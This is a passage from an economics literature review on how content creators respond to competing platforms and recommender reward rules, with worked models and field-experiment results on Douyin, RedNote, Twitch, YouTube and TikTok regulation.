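| Similarity to the average RedNote content | 0.811 | +0.015 |

The last two rows use cosine similarity. The move toward RedNote's style is statistically clear but small. The angle between a creator's Douyin posts and typical RedNote content narrowed from about 36 degrees to 34. The creators' topics drifted further from their own starting point, by about 6% of the baseline.

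Even the small move toward RedNote may be partly an artefact of how similarity was measured. Rao and colleagues averaged each creator's posts over a month before comparing them with RedNote. An average of more posts varies less, which tends to bring it closer to any other average. Creators posted more after joining, so their measured similarity could have risen without any change of style. The researchers also compared titles, descriptions and hashtags rather than the videos.

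The gain in engagement came mostly from a larger audience. Once Rao and colleagues accounted for follower counts, joining RedNote had no clear effect on likes per post. People who discovered a creator on RedNote apparently then followed them on Douyin. The size of this gain in followers is less certain than its direction. Creators' average following rose from 1.64 million to 1.74 million within three months of joining, only 6%. The difference may be partly because smaller creators gained proportionally more, while the largest ones dominate a simple average.

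The results depended heavily on how crowded a creator's category was on the second platform, RedNote. In the five most crowded categories (lifestyle, humour, fashion, travel and food), the gain in likes was close to zero. Creators in these categories also accounted for nearly all the change in topics. The similarity between their later and early work fell by about 0.07, while other creators' work hardly changed on this measure. This fits the optimistic view that creators look for less crowded topics when they face more rivals, although Rao and colleagues do not show whether users lacked content on the new topics.

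The study provides little evidence about user welfare, because more likes may mean that more people saw the posts rather than that each person enjoyed them more. Creators also chose when to join, usually after their growth on Douyin had stalled. That growth might have recovered anyway, although including later joiners in the comparison group helps to account for this. Rao and colleagues describe their results as short-run effects and leave the longer-run equilibrium as an open question.

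### YouTube channels after the launch of Twitch Prime

Abolfathi (2025), in *Multihoming and single-homing complementors' responses to intensified between-platform competition*, found a less favourable side of multihoming by examining how gaming channels responded to stronger competition between two American platforms, Twitch and YouTube. In 2016 Amazon linked Twitch, its live-streaming service, to the Prime subscription, exposing it to more than 60 million Prime users. Until then, Twitch had mostly served dedicated gamers and posed little threat to YouTube.

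*Pledge Your Allegiance?*, Abolfathi's own summary of the study in Platform Papers, describes data on about 2,000 YouTube and Twitch channels, with more than 20,000 monthly observations. Before the change, multihoming channels produced more content than single-homing ones and performed better. Afterwards, they cut their output by roughly 10% and lost more subscribers than single-homing channels, which increased their output. Multihoming channels also streamed less on Twitch, so they don't appear to have been moving their work there from YouTube.

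Abolfathi explains the difference with a model in which creators work both to attract an audience directly and to help their platform win users from its rival. A single-homing creator benefits from both, but a multihoming creator benefits much less from the second because it can still reach users who move from one of its platforms to the other.

A simplified calculation shows the logic. Suppose that effort $e$ costs $e^2/2$ and earns the creator $e$ directly. It also draws users from the rival platform, which adds $ge$ to the creator's earnings on the platform that gains them and takes $ge$ from its earnings on the other. The best levels of effort are then

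$$e_{\text{single}} = 1 + g, \qquad e_{\text{multi}} = 1.$$

When the platforms serve different people, few users switch and $g$ is close to zero. If the platforms start to compete for the same users and $g$ rises to 0.1, single-homing creators work 10% harder and multihoming creators work as hard as before. In this version, multihoming creators work less only if something else lowers the return on their effort, such as losing viewers to the extra content from single-homing creators.

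The main difficulty with this explanation is that one small channel has almost no influence on whether YouTube or Twitch wins, so it has little reason to work harder for its platform's sake. The explanation suits stars better. When Ninja, a star of the game Fortnite, left Twitch for Microsoft's rival service Mixer, the remaining streamers produced about 20% less content, and their channels drew 12.5% fewer viewers on average, according to Platform Papers' *Star Wars*. The control group was German streamers, whose viewers rarely watched Ninja. The result shows that a single creator can affect a platform's whole audience, but few of the 2,000 channels could have done so.

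Another, simpler possibility is that the channels already on both platforms made content that suited Twitch's new, broader audience less well. Their output would then have dropped because of the kind of content they made, not because they were less loyal to either platform. Abolfathi presents the model as a plausible explanation for the pattern, but the pattern alone is not enough to rule out others.

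### Why multihoming helped in one study and not in the other

Rao and colleagues study what happens when a creator joins a second platform, while Abolfathi studies how creators already on two platforms respond when the rivalry between those platforms intensifies. The same creator could gain followers by joining a second platform and then put in less effort when the platforms begin to compete for the same audience. Abolfathi's finding that multihoming channels did better before 2016 supports this reading.

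Rao and colleagues offer a model of attention that can accommodate both results. Let $V$ be a creator's appeal to a viewer, including how well known the creator is, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how far time spent with the creator on one platform replaces time on the other. If the creator suits both platforms equally well, the attention received on the first is

$$a = \frac{V}{1+\gamma}.$$

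Multihoming raises $V$, because more people come across the creator, but it may also raise $\gamma$. Suppose $V$ rises from 1 to 1.3. If $\gamma$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, attention on the first platform rises from 0.83 to 0.93, but if $\gamma$ rises to 0.6, attention falls to 0.81. The gain on Douyin suggests that the increase in $V$ had the larger effect there. Twitch Prime may have raised $\gamma$ for channels that had already benefited from being on both platforms.

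Similarity between platforms cannot be the whole explanation, because RedNote and Douyin were becoming more alike during the years when creators gained from joining both. RedNote introduced a short-video channel in August 2020, and Douyin added photo-and-text posts in October 2021. Creators saw no gain in RedNote's crowded categories, which suggests that competition from other creators also matters.

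The effort of working on two platforms, $c$, may matter as well. A creator can upload a finished short video to RedNote in minutes, while a Twitch stream takes hours that the creator could have spent making YouTube videos. In the sports and travel example, $c$ would be low for Douyin and RedNote and high for YouTube and Twitch. Researchers could test this by following the Chinese creators through a sudden change in rivalry and comparing those who mostly copy their posts with those who make separate content for each platform.

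The two studies point in opposite directions on whether users get more content. Creators posted more on Douyin after joining a second platform, but multihoming channels posted less when Twitch became a stronger rival. Neither study measures the total amount or variety of content available to a typical user.

### Niche and broad content when platforms compete

In Casner and Teh's *Content-hosting platforms* (2022), two platforms compete and creators choose what kind of content to make. A creator's content has breadth $x$, the probability that a given viewer likes it. Broad content pleases more people, but fans of niche content will pay more for extras such as members-only videos, so the amount $v(x)$ that a fan would pay falls as $x$ rises.

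A platform can offer "discovery", meaning recommendations funded by advertising, or "membership", meaning tools that let creators sell extras while the platform takes a commission. It can also offer both. YouTube and Twitch combine the two, and Patreon mainly offers membership. Recommendations favour broad content to a degree $r$ that the platform chooses. A creator then picks $x$ to maximize

$$x^{1+r}\,\big[a + b\,v(x)\big],$$

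where $a$ is advertising revenue per viewer and $b$ measures how much of the potential income from extras reaches the creator after commission. The first factor is the size of the audience and the second is the income from each viewer.

If $v(x) = 1 - x$, the best choice is

$$x = \frac{1+r}{2+r} \cdot \frac{a+b}{b},$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, breadth is 0.6 when recommendations are random ($r = 0$), 0.8 when $r = 1$, and 0.96 when $r = 3$. A higher commission also makes content broader, because creators keep less of what their most devoted fans pay. If it halves $b$, breadth under random recommendations rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

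Competition between platforms affects the breadth of content in two opposite ways. If both platforms offer membership, creators sell through the one with the lower commission, so the platforms undercut each other. Creators then keep more of their sales, and content becomes more niche. Fewer people find something they like, so advertising revenue falls. The platforms therefore avoid this contest by choosing different business models. In equilibrium, one offers only discovery, and the other offers either membership alone or membership and discovery, depending on how much advertising earns.

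The platform that offers only discovery earns no commission, so it favours broad content as strongly as it can. A monopolist with both services would sometimes favour broad content less strongly, since niche content brings in more commission. Casner and Teh prove that if recommendations can favour broad content strongly enough, content is at least as broad with two platforms as with one.

In the model, broader content is good for users. They search until they find something they like, which takes an average of $1/x$ attempts when content has breadth $x$. If each attempt costs 0.3, searching costs an average of 0.5 at a breadth of 0.6 and 0.31 at a breadth of 0.96. Users gain nothing from the extras, because creators charge fans exactly what the extras are worth to them.

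This conclusion depends on the assumption in Casner and Teh's model that every viewer is equally likely to enjoy a given item. In the earlier example, travel fans lose everything they had when a creator moves from travel to sports. A similar move would help everyone in Casner and Teh's model, because it has no group that broad content leaves out. The result therefore shows that rivalry can change what creators make, but we can't use it to determine whether small audiences gain or lose.

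Creators in the model also make a single item and can post it to either or both discovery services at no extra cost. This rules out the kind of loss that arises when creators who each use only one platform divide a small audience. The assumption only partly fits the Douyin creators, who made most of their posts for a single platform.

### When quality depends on who joins

Rival platforms can also end up with different content because they attract different people. In *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*, users make the content, and each user joins one of two platforms, weighing its quality against its size. The users who care most about quality also make the best content, which the paper describes as realistic for hobby forums and academic sites.

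Let $w$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, be the weight a user puts on a platform's size. The user's benefit from platform $j$ is

$$Q_j + w\,n_j - a_j,$$

where $Q_j$ is the average quality of content there, $n_j$ is the platform's share of users and $a_j$ is its amount of advertising. The quality of a user's own content is $q_0 - kw$, so $k$ measures how strongly the ability to make good content goes with caring about it.

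Suppose that platform 1 is larger and that a share $c$ of users, those with the lowest $w$, choose platform 2. Wherever the dividing line falls, average quality is higher on platform 2 by $k/2$. The user on the line is indifferent when

$$c\,(1-2c) = a_1 - a_2 + \frac{k}{2}.$$

With $k = 0.1$ and equal advertising, the smaller platform attracts about 6% of users. If the larger platform's advertising exceeds its rival's by 0.05, the smaller one attracts 14%, and the larger one loses some of its best contributors. The left side of the equation can never exceed 1/8, so if platform 1's advertising exceeds its rival's by more than 0.075, no stable division exists with platform 1 as the larger platform, and everyone leaves for the rival. The risk of losing contributors therefore limits advertising, and more so when $k$ is high.

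The paper concludes that the dominant platform takes the whole market with advertising of $1/8 - k/2$, while its rival sets advertising to zero and earns nothing. The paper's own formulas do not support this. At $k = 0.1$, the dominant platform's advertising is 0.075, and the equation above gives the rival a quarter of the users. The rival could then raise its advertising to 0.02, keep 15% of users and make a profit, so these advertising levels are not an equilibrium. The model's account of how users sort between platforms is more reliable. A small platform can have better content than a large one because of which users choose it, even if its ranking is no better.

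The paper applies the same reasoning to Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, treating its toxic posts as equivalent to advertising. The American Economic Association opened more civil alternatives, but they failed to displace it. The model explains this by the attraction of a larger audience.

Each user in this model contributes content of the same quality on either platform and doesn't choose what to make. Competition therefore changes where content appears but not its total quality. If more users move to the smaller platform, average quality falls on both, because the newcomers make worse content than the users already there but better content than those who stay on the larger one.

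### Platforms that copy each other's formats

Over the past decade, the main platforms have moved toward the same product. Guerra (2026), in *The Short Video Format*, traces short video to Vine, which offered six-second looping clips in 2013, and to Snapchat, which introduced vertical videos that vanished after a day. Instagram copied the vanishing format with Stories in 2016. TikTok then made short vertical videos permanent and built its service around them. Instagram responded with Reels in 2020 and YouTube with Shorts in 2021. Google made a short-video tab permanent in its search menu in 2025, and Netflix has been testing a vertical feed in its mobile apps.

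This convergence was important evidence in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg rejected the US Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking". He found that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube had "evolved to have nearly identical main features", as Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals* reports. He also called Reels, TikTok's videos and Shorts "virtually—and deliberately—indistinguishable in function and user experience", according to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*. Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends, SpaceDaily reported.

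The court also found that people treat these services as substitutes. A&O Shearman's *Meta “Holds No Monopoly” And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit* lists the evidence, including service outages, India's ban on TikTok, and an experiment that paid people to change their use of apps. In each case, people moved substantial time to the other services. The court noted that creators post identical short videos on several of them.

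Free platforms have the same reason to become similar that shops have to locate close together in Hotelling's model without prices. A platform that offers what its rival does can keep users who would otherwise switch to the rival. Meta added Reels to keep people who were moving to TikTok. This is not necessarily bad for users, who may get a format they like without switching.

Shared formats have mixed effects on what creators supply. They make it easier to post to a second platform, so in the sports and travel example, small audiences on both platforms are more likely to be served. They also make the platforms closer substitutes, which in Abolfathi's account leads multihoming creators to put in less effort. And when the same videos appear on every platform, a user who is unhappy with one feed will find much the same material on the next. Rao and colleagues expect platforms in this position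 to compete through recommendations and support for creators rather than through exclusive content.

None of this shows that the content has converged. Two platforms can both show vertical clips under a minute long and still cover different topics. The court was deciding which companies compete with Meta, not whether users had lost variety, and Meta had a strong interest in proving that its rivals were similar. Measuring a loss of variety would require comparing what each platform shows over time, with and without the videos that creators post on several platforms.

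### What the models of rival platforms leave out

Few models have both rival platforms and creators who make a choice of any kind, and fewer still let creators choose their content:

| Model | What platforms choose | What creators choose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and Teh | Business model, commission, ranking | Niche or broad content, price of extras | Groups with different tastes, gaming, separate content for each platform |
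| Abolfathi | Nothing; the change in exposure comes from outside | Effort | Choice of topic |
| Rao and colleagues | Nothing | Whether to join a second platform | Choice of content, other creators' responses |
| *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* | Amount of advertising | Which platform to join | Choice of content, multihoming |

*Content Exclusivity on Advertising Revenue–Sharing Platforms* models two advertising-funded platforms that share revenue with content providers and can use exclusive contracts to stop them from multihoming. Exclusivity reduces crowding by leaving fewer providers on each platform. It also makes a generous revenue share less effective at attracting providers from the rival. In the sports and travel example, exclusive contracts would turn five multihoming creators into five single-homing ones and lower user welfare from 100 to 80. Providers would benefit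 from the reduced crowding, but travel fans would be worse off.

Recent work on recommendation still often assumes a single platform. For example, *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models creators who pay to produce content and a monopolist platform that shows viewers their work and its own advertisements.

Gaming is the most important omission, because whether competition between platforms protects users depends on how creators respond to a better ranking rule. Suppose that 90 users are on a platform that ranks by engagement and 10 are on a smaller one that ranks by quality. Two creators each make a clickbait video and post it on both platforms, where they split the audience and get 50 views each. Either creator could make an honest version for the smaller platform and win all 10 of its users instead of five. If making a second version costs more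 than the five extra views are worth, neither creator does it. The smaller platform's users then see clickbait made for the larger one, however well their platform ranks the videos it has.

Easy cross-posting helped the travel fans, but it makes this problem worse because a creator can reach the smaller platform without adapting to it. Which effect is larger depends on how much effort a separate version takes compared with a copy, and on how many users the better platform has. To compare the two effects, a model would need creators who choose topic, quality and gaming separately for each platform, and users who can move between platforms. None of the models in the table has all of these features.

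## Can a platform remove the losses by changing its rules?

A platform decides how to rank and pay for content, so it can try to correct the losses itself. Theorists have found rules that would lead creators to make nearly the best possible content, and field experiments confirm that creators respond when a platform redistributes views. It is less clear that a platform would adopt such rules while its rivals keep theirs. One remedy, described earlier, is to stop recommending creators whose quality falls too low. The designs below change what creators earn or who sees their work.

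### Paying creators for what they add

Under most reward schemes, the total reward to all creators does not fall when one creator's content becomes a better match for users. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* that this property, together with some basic fairness conditions, can make a loss unavoidable.

The example has $n$ creators and $2n$ users. A popular topic has $n+1$ fans, and each of the other $n-1$ users wants a different niche topic. If all the creators make the popular topic, together they earn at least as much per fan as a single creator would earn there alone. Each creator therefore earns at least $1/n$ of that amount from each of the $n+1$ fans. This total is more than the one fan of a niche topic would bring, so no creator leaves the popular topic. When $n$ is large and users see lists of $K$ items, user welfare is at most $K/(K+1)$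 of the best possible, which is half for a single recommendation and five sixths for a list of five.

Adding more creators solved the problem in the sports and travel example, but it doesn't here, because each additional creator comes with another tiny niche and no niche becomes large enough to support a creator.

The proposed solution is a "backward" reward, which depends only on the creators ranked below. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$ be the match between a user and each creator's content, with $\sigma_{n+1} = 0$. The creator in position $i$ earns

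$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} \int_{\sigma_{k+1}}^{\sigma_k} f_k(t)\,dt, \qquad f_1(t) \ge f_2(t) \ge \dots \ge f_n(t) \ge 0,$$

where the platform chooses the functions $f_k$. If it sets each $f_k$ equal to $r_k$, the attention users give to position $k$, the reward becomes

$$\sum_{k=i}^{n} r_k\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}).$$

When users look only at the first item, the top creator earns $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$, its lead over the runner-up, and everyone else earns nothing.

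This rule corrects the earlier example with items A, B and C, where the first creator made A although B was better for users. Paid by its lead, the creator would earn:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Total reward | User welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes A | 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Makes B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The creator now chooses B. Its gain of 0.6 equals the gain in user welfare because, under the simplified formula, a creator earns exactly what users would lose if it left the platform. In the top-$K$ model, creators earned at least that much, and any excess was a reward for taking an audience from rivals.

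If creators change their content one at a time, and only when it benefits them, each change therefore raises user welfare (net of any production costs). They always reach a pure equilibrium, and at least one equilibrium is the best possible outcome. The Shapley mediator described earlier belongs to the same family, with $f_k = 1/k$.

Creators can still get stuck making their weaker content. Suppose one user wants sports and another wants travel. The first creator can make travel content worth 1 or sports content worth 0.6, and the second has the opposite strengths. If each starts with its weaker topic, each earns 0.6. A creator that switched would compete with the other's 0.6 and earn only its lead of 0.4, so neither switches. User welfare stays at 1.2 when it could be 2. If the weaker content were worth 0.5, the price of anarchy would be 2, so in the worst case the rule is no better than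 paying by engagement.

Creators may also find the rule hard to accept. A creator never loses by improving its own match, but two equally good creators on the same topic both earn nothing from it. The model also takes the match scores as given. If creators can raise their scores with clickbait, the platform would pay them for being better at clickbait than their rivals.

### Giving neglected users more weight

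Creators may neglect an audience because they don't know it exists. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators only try small changes to their content and keep those that increase their rewards. A creator whose content suits a popular taste can then keep making it even if a larger change would earn more. The platform knows more about users than creators do, and can pass on some of that knowledge through the rewards it sets.

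In their method, each user $x$ has a weight $w(x)$, which multiplies whatever a creator earns from that user. The platform regularly updates the weights according to the average benefit $\bar\pi(x)$ that the user has been getting:

$$w_{\text{new}}(x) \propto w(x)\, e^{-\alpha \bar\pi(x)}.$$

Each update raises the weight of poorly served users relative to others, at a speed set by $\alpha$. Suppose there are 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and two creators who both make sports content. Sports fans get a benefit of 1 and travel fans get 0, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ each update multiplies the relative weight of a travel fan by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. After two updates, a travel fan counts as much as 2.7 sports fans. Travel content is then worth $20 \times 2.7 = 54$ to a creator, compared with 40 for half of the sports audience, so one creator switches. Both groups now get the same benefit, so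 the relative weights stop changing.

Very small groups need very large weights. In the paper's simulations, the weights stay between 0.2 and 5, so one user can count as much as 25 others at most. If one user in a thousand wants travel content, then even with the largest difference in weights, it would take about 40 creators, instead of about a thousand, before one served that user.

A platform that can't change payments can use the same weights in its ranking by considering more candidate items for users with high weights. This version did best in the simulations and helped groups of every size. Changing the payments helped small groups but slightly hurt large ones.

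The researchers tested the ranking version for three weeks on a large, unnamed short-video platform. They set up two closed groups, each with 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users, and users saw only videos by creators in their own group. Separating the creators too matters because most platform experiments vary only what users see, and creators hardly notice. Normally the platform matched each new video only with users for whom it was in the top 1% by predicted relevance. The test relaxed this threshold for groups of users with high weights.

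Likes per view rose by 1.13%, and the number of topics each user watched rose by 0.71%. The gain in likes was smallest in the five largest user groups, at 0.43%. Among creators with more than 1,000 followers, the number active each day was 0.2% lower than in the control group in the first week, 0.24% higher in the second, and 0.48% higher in the third.

Yao and colleagues infer that creators made more content for niche groups. The published results don't establish this, because a wider choice of existing videos could also raise likes and variety. The weights also depended on how each group's like rate had changed over the previous two days, so a group with a low but steady like rate would not have gained weight, even though the theory is about such groups.

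How cautiously a platform estimates tastes also affects what creators make. Platforms usually shrink their estimates toward zero to avoid overreacting to noisy data, a technique called regularization. Suppose a user's true interest is 0.8 in sports and 0.4 in travel, and the platform has seen reactions to nine sports videos and one travel video. With a regularization strength of 1, the estimates are on average

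$$0.8 \times \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times \frac{1}{1+1} = 0.2.$$

If every existing video is purely about sports or purely about travel, the error is harmless, because sports is still the right choice. But creators who tailor their videos to the estimates will mix sports and travel at 3.6 to 1, when the user would prefer 2 to 1. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* proves that, for a single user who prefers popular content, the best amount of regularization is lower when creators adapt than when content is fixed. Simulations with film ratings and Amazon reviews gave the same result.

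### Dividing views by rank

A platform can also decide how much exposure to give the best item, the second best and so on. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) derives the best way to divide exposure when all users agree on what is good. Each of $n$ creators chooses a quality $q$ at a cost of $q^\gamma$, and the platform shows the $i$-th best item with probability $p_i$.

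As in the clickbait example, creators randomize at equilibrium. Consider an item good enough to beat any given rival with probability $x$. Its expected exposure is

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \binom{n-1}{i-1} x^{n-i} (1-x)^{i-1}.$$

If the lowest-ranked item gets no exposure, every quality that creators choose just breaks even, so $q^\gamma = h(x)$. This gives both the average quality of all content and the average quality of what users see:

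$$\text{all content} = \int_0^1 h(x)^{1/\gamma}\,dx, \qquad \text{content shown} = n \int_0^1 h(x)^{1 + 1/\gamma}\,dx.$$

With three creators and $\gamma = 2$, the results are:

| Exposure for first, second and third place | Quality of content shown | Quality of all content |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Equal exposure for everyone removes any reason to make an effort. Showing only the best item is always best for the content that users see. It also gives the highest average over all content if $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma$ is above 1, so that each improvement costs more than the last, an equal split among everyone but the last does better on that average. A platform may care about both, for example because it wants a good stock of content for the future. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that the best compromise always has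 the same form,

$$p_1 \ge p_2 = p_3 = \dots = p_{n-1} \ge p_n = 0,$$

so the platform only has to decide how large a bonus to give first place.

A platform can't keep average quality high by changing how it divides views if the number of creators grows and the total reward doesn't. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, point out that $n$ creators who share a total reward of 1 can't spend more than $1/n$ each on average. If quality $q$ costs $q^2$, average quality is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for a hundred creators. The paper proposes charging creators an entry fee and adding the money to the reward pool, and proves that this can raise quality.

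Both papers treat quality as a single scale, so they don't account for the travel fans. An entry fee would hurt creators with small audiences most, because their possible reward is lowest. A platform whose users have different tastes would need a separate contest for each kind of user, and the smallest contests might attract no creators.

### Accurate matching reduces the volume of content

The designs so far try to improve what creators make. A platform also needs them to keep posting, and accurate recommendations can discourage that. In Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, each creator has a fixed topic and chooses only how much to upload. If creator $i$ uploads $x_i$ items that match a user to degree $w_i$, its share of the user's attention is

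$$P_i = \frac{x_i\, e^{w_i/\tau}}{\sum_k x_k\, e^{w_k/\tau}}.$$

As in exposure games, a higher temperature $\tau$ spreads attention over more creators, which the paper calls more exploration.

Suppose there are two creators, with matches of 0.9 and 0.5, and each upload costs as much as 1% of the user's attention is worth. At equilibrium both creators upload the same amount, $P(1-P)/0.01$, where $P$ is the better creator's share:

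| Temperature | Better creator's share | Average match | Total uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.70 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.85 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.89 | 3.5 |

When the ranking decides almost everything, neither creator gains much from another upload, because the better one already has the audience and the other can't win it. Yao and colleagues prove that when users have identical tastes, their satisfaction always rises as matching becomes more accurate, but total uploads fall once accuracy passes a certain level.

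They tested the trade-off by simulation, with 200 creators and 1,000 users, using both artificial data and MovieLens ratings. Total uploads again fell as satisfaction rose. They then used an algorithm to choose the amount of exploration that maximized satisfaction plus half the volume. This combined score was more than 20% higher than with almost exact matching. The algorithm explored most with users who liked many creators about equally, since a less exact match reduces their satisfaction only slightly.

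The size of that gain depends on how much value the researchers chose to give volume. Their measure of satisfaction doesn't change if every creator doubles its uploads, so the benefit of having more to watch enters only through the added term. Some of the extra uploads also come from creators posting more just to hold their share. Because creators can't change topic in this model, it misses the effect found in exposure games, where a high temperature drew all creators toward the average user.

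### Experiments on who gets the views

Two sets of field experiments measured how viewing and uploading respond when a platform moves attention away from its stars or toward its smallest creators. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, worked with a large video-sharing platform for eight days in January 2021. For a random 10% of users, the platform stopped recommending a group of very popular creators, who made up less than 0.05% of all creators. Another 10% served as a control group.

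The average popularity of the creators recommended to treated users fell by about 26%. These users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos. The platform did not pay for uploads, so money can't explain the increase. The users had not become more popular either, and their videos drew no more engagement than before. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to post when the creators they see are less intimidating.

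In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang report two experiments that an Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. They define small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of creators. In the first experiment, the platform stopped recommending half of the small creators' videos to some viewers. Those viewers watched 0.33% more on average, but the most active among them, who care more about variety, watched less.

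In the second experiment, the platform raised the ranking of some small creators' videos. The main results of the two studies were:

| Change | Effect on viewing time | Effect on uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold very popular creators | −1.34% | +2.71%, by the viewers themselves |
| Remove half of small creators' videos | +0.33% | Not the aim of the test |
| Give small creators 266% more exposure | Not the aim of the test | +5.87%, by those creators |

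In both studies, people watched slightly more when the platform favoured established creators. The effects on uploads have different causes, because Zeng and colleagues changed what people saw, while the 2022 experiment changed how many people saw their uploads.

Small creators given extra exposure received almost four times as many views as the control group but posted only about 6% more videos, with no loss of quality. The response was stronger among those who were already more popular. The platform also couldn't give every small creator the same boost, because total attention is limited. If some of the extra views came from small creators in the control group, the comparison overstates what a general policy would achieve.

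Viewing time measures engagement, so a 1.34% fall doesn't show that users were worse off. Neither study followed creators long enough to see whether content became more varied. The experiments show that a platform judging changes by short-run viewing time will tend to favour its stars and won't count the uploads it loses.

### Why a platform may show people the wrong videos

A platform interested only in advertising revenue can still have reason to give up some attention it could sell to advertisers. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss model a monopolist that can show a viewer either an advertisement or a creator's work. Showing the work gives the creator a reason to improve it. Better work holds other viewers' attention, so the platform has more attention to sell.

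Suppose that a viewer loses 1 unit of value in time by watching a video, that each extra view leads a travel creator to raise quality by 0.1 units, and that there are 20 travel fans. If the platform shows a travel video to a sports fan with no interest in travel, that viewer loses 1, but the travel fans gain $20 \times 0.1 = 2$ in total from the higher quality. The platform gains from the mismatch because viewers who get more from the videos will sit through more advertising. Sports fans stay as long as the rest of their feed makes up for the loss.

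With fewer than ten travel fans, the platform would lose more from the mismatched view than it gained. The model therefore predicts that creators with large audiences and high ability will reach people outside their field, while small categories may get too little exposure to survive. The platform is even more selective because it can't fully observe how much viewers value quality or how able creators are. The model also implies that privacy rules, by limiting what platforms know, may reduce the number of niche categories they support.

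A platform that can also pay creators can replace some of this exposure with money. Under a mild condition, it rewards creators below a certain ability only with views, and gives those above it a fixed amount of exposure plus money. If advertising becomes more profitable, each view is worth more to the platform as a chance to advertise, so it pays creators more and mismatches viewers less. Rules that make advertising less profitable could therefore make recommendations less accurate. This prediction goes against the common view that advertising distorts feeds, and researchers could test it by comparing feeds before and after a change in advertising rules.

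### What better rules cost a platform with rivals

All of these designs assume a single platform. If there is a rival, the sports fans in the last example could move to a service that shows the same sports videos without the travel clips. If the travel creator posts on both services, the rival's users also get the better travel videos, while sports fans on the first platform sit through the clips. As when platforms share data, each platform would prefer the other to accept the loss.

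The same problem weakens better payment rules. Return to the 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and two creators, and suppose that creators can post on two platforms for free. One platform, with a share $s$ of each audience, pays creators by their lead. Its rival pays by the view. If both creators make sports content, they earn nothing on the first platform and $40(1-s)$ each on the second. A creator who switches to travel earns 20 in total. Switching pays only if

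$$20 > 40(1-s), \qquad \text{that is, if } s > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A platform with less than half the market can't get travel videos made by changing only its own rule. A larger platform can, but its rival's travel fans get the same videos, so the better rule gives it no advantage in attracting users. If both platforms adopt the rule, one creator switches to travel regardless of the platforms' sizes.

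Restraint in design can cost a platform part of its audience. In the example from Ichihashi and Kim's model, two platforms share one unit of a user's time, and each chooses an addictiveness of 0.168. Suppose one of them removes its addictive features while the other is free to respond:

| | Time on the restrained platform | Time on its rival | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds back | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
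| One holds back, rival unchanged | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| One holds back, rival responds | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| A rule binds both | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

The rival responds by raising its addictiveness to 0.24, which it can do because the user now gets more from having both apps and will put up with more addictiveness before deleting one. The restrained platform ends up with 24% less of the user's time, and so 24% less revenue. The user keeps less than a third of the gain that a common rule would bring at no cost to either platform.

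These figures again depend on users having little spare time and keeping both apps. If users do have time to spare, a rule common to both platforms does reduce the time they spend on them. The field evidence is thin because neither Facebook's 2018 ranking change nor the 2021 experiment shows how much of the lost time went to rivals.

A common rule would also help with gaming. In the earlier example, a platform with 10 of the 100 users ranked videos by quality, but creators sent it the clickbait they had made for its larger rival. If both platforms ranked by quality, an honest video would win all 100 users instead of 50. But a regulator can't observe quality any better than the platforms can, so it can more easily forbid a design feature than require ranking by quality.

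### The European case against TikTok

The European Union has begun to do this under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design in breach of the act, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to the Commission, TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and had screen-time tools that were too easy to dismiss.

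The Commission said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting the recommender, and introducing effective breaks, including at night. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the fine could be up to 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance had reportedly hoped for a turnover of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

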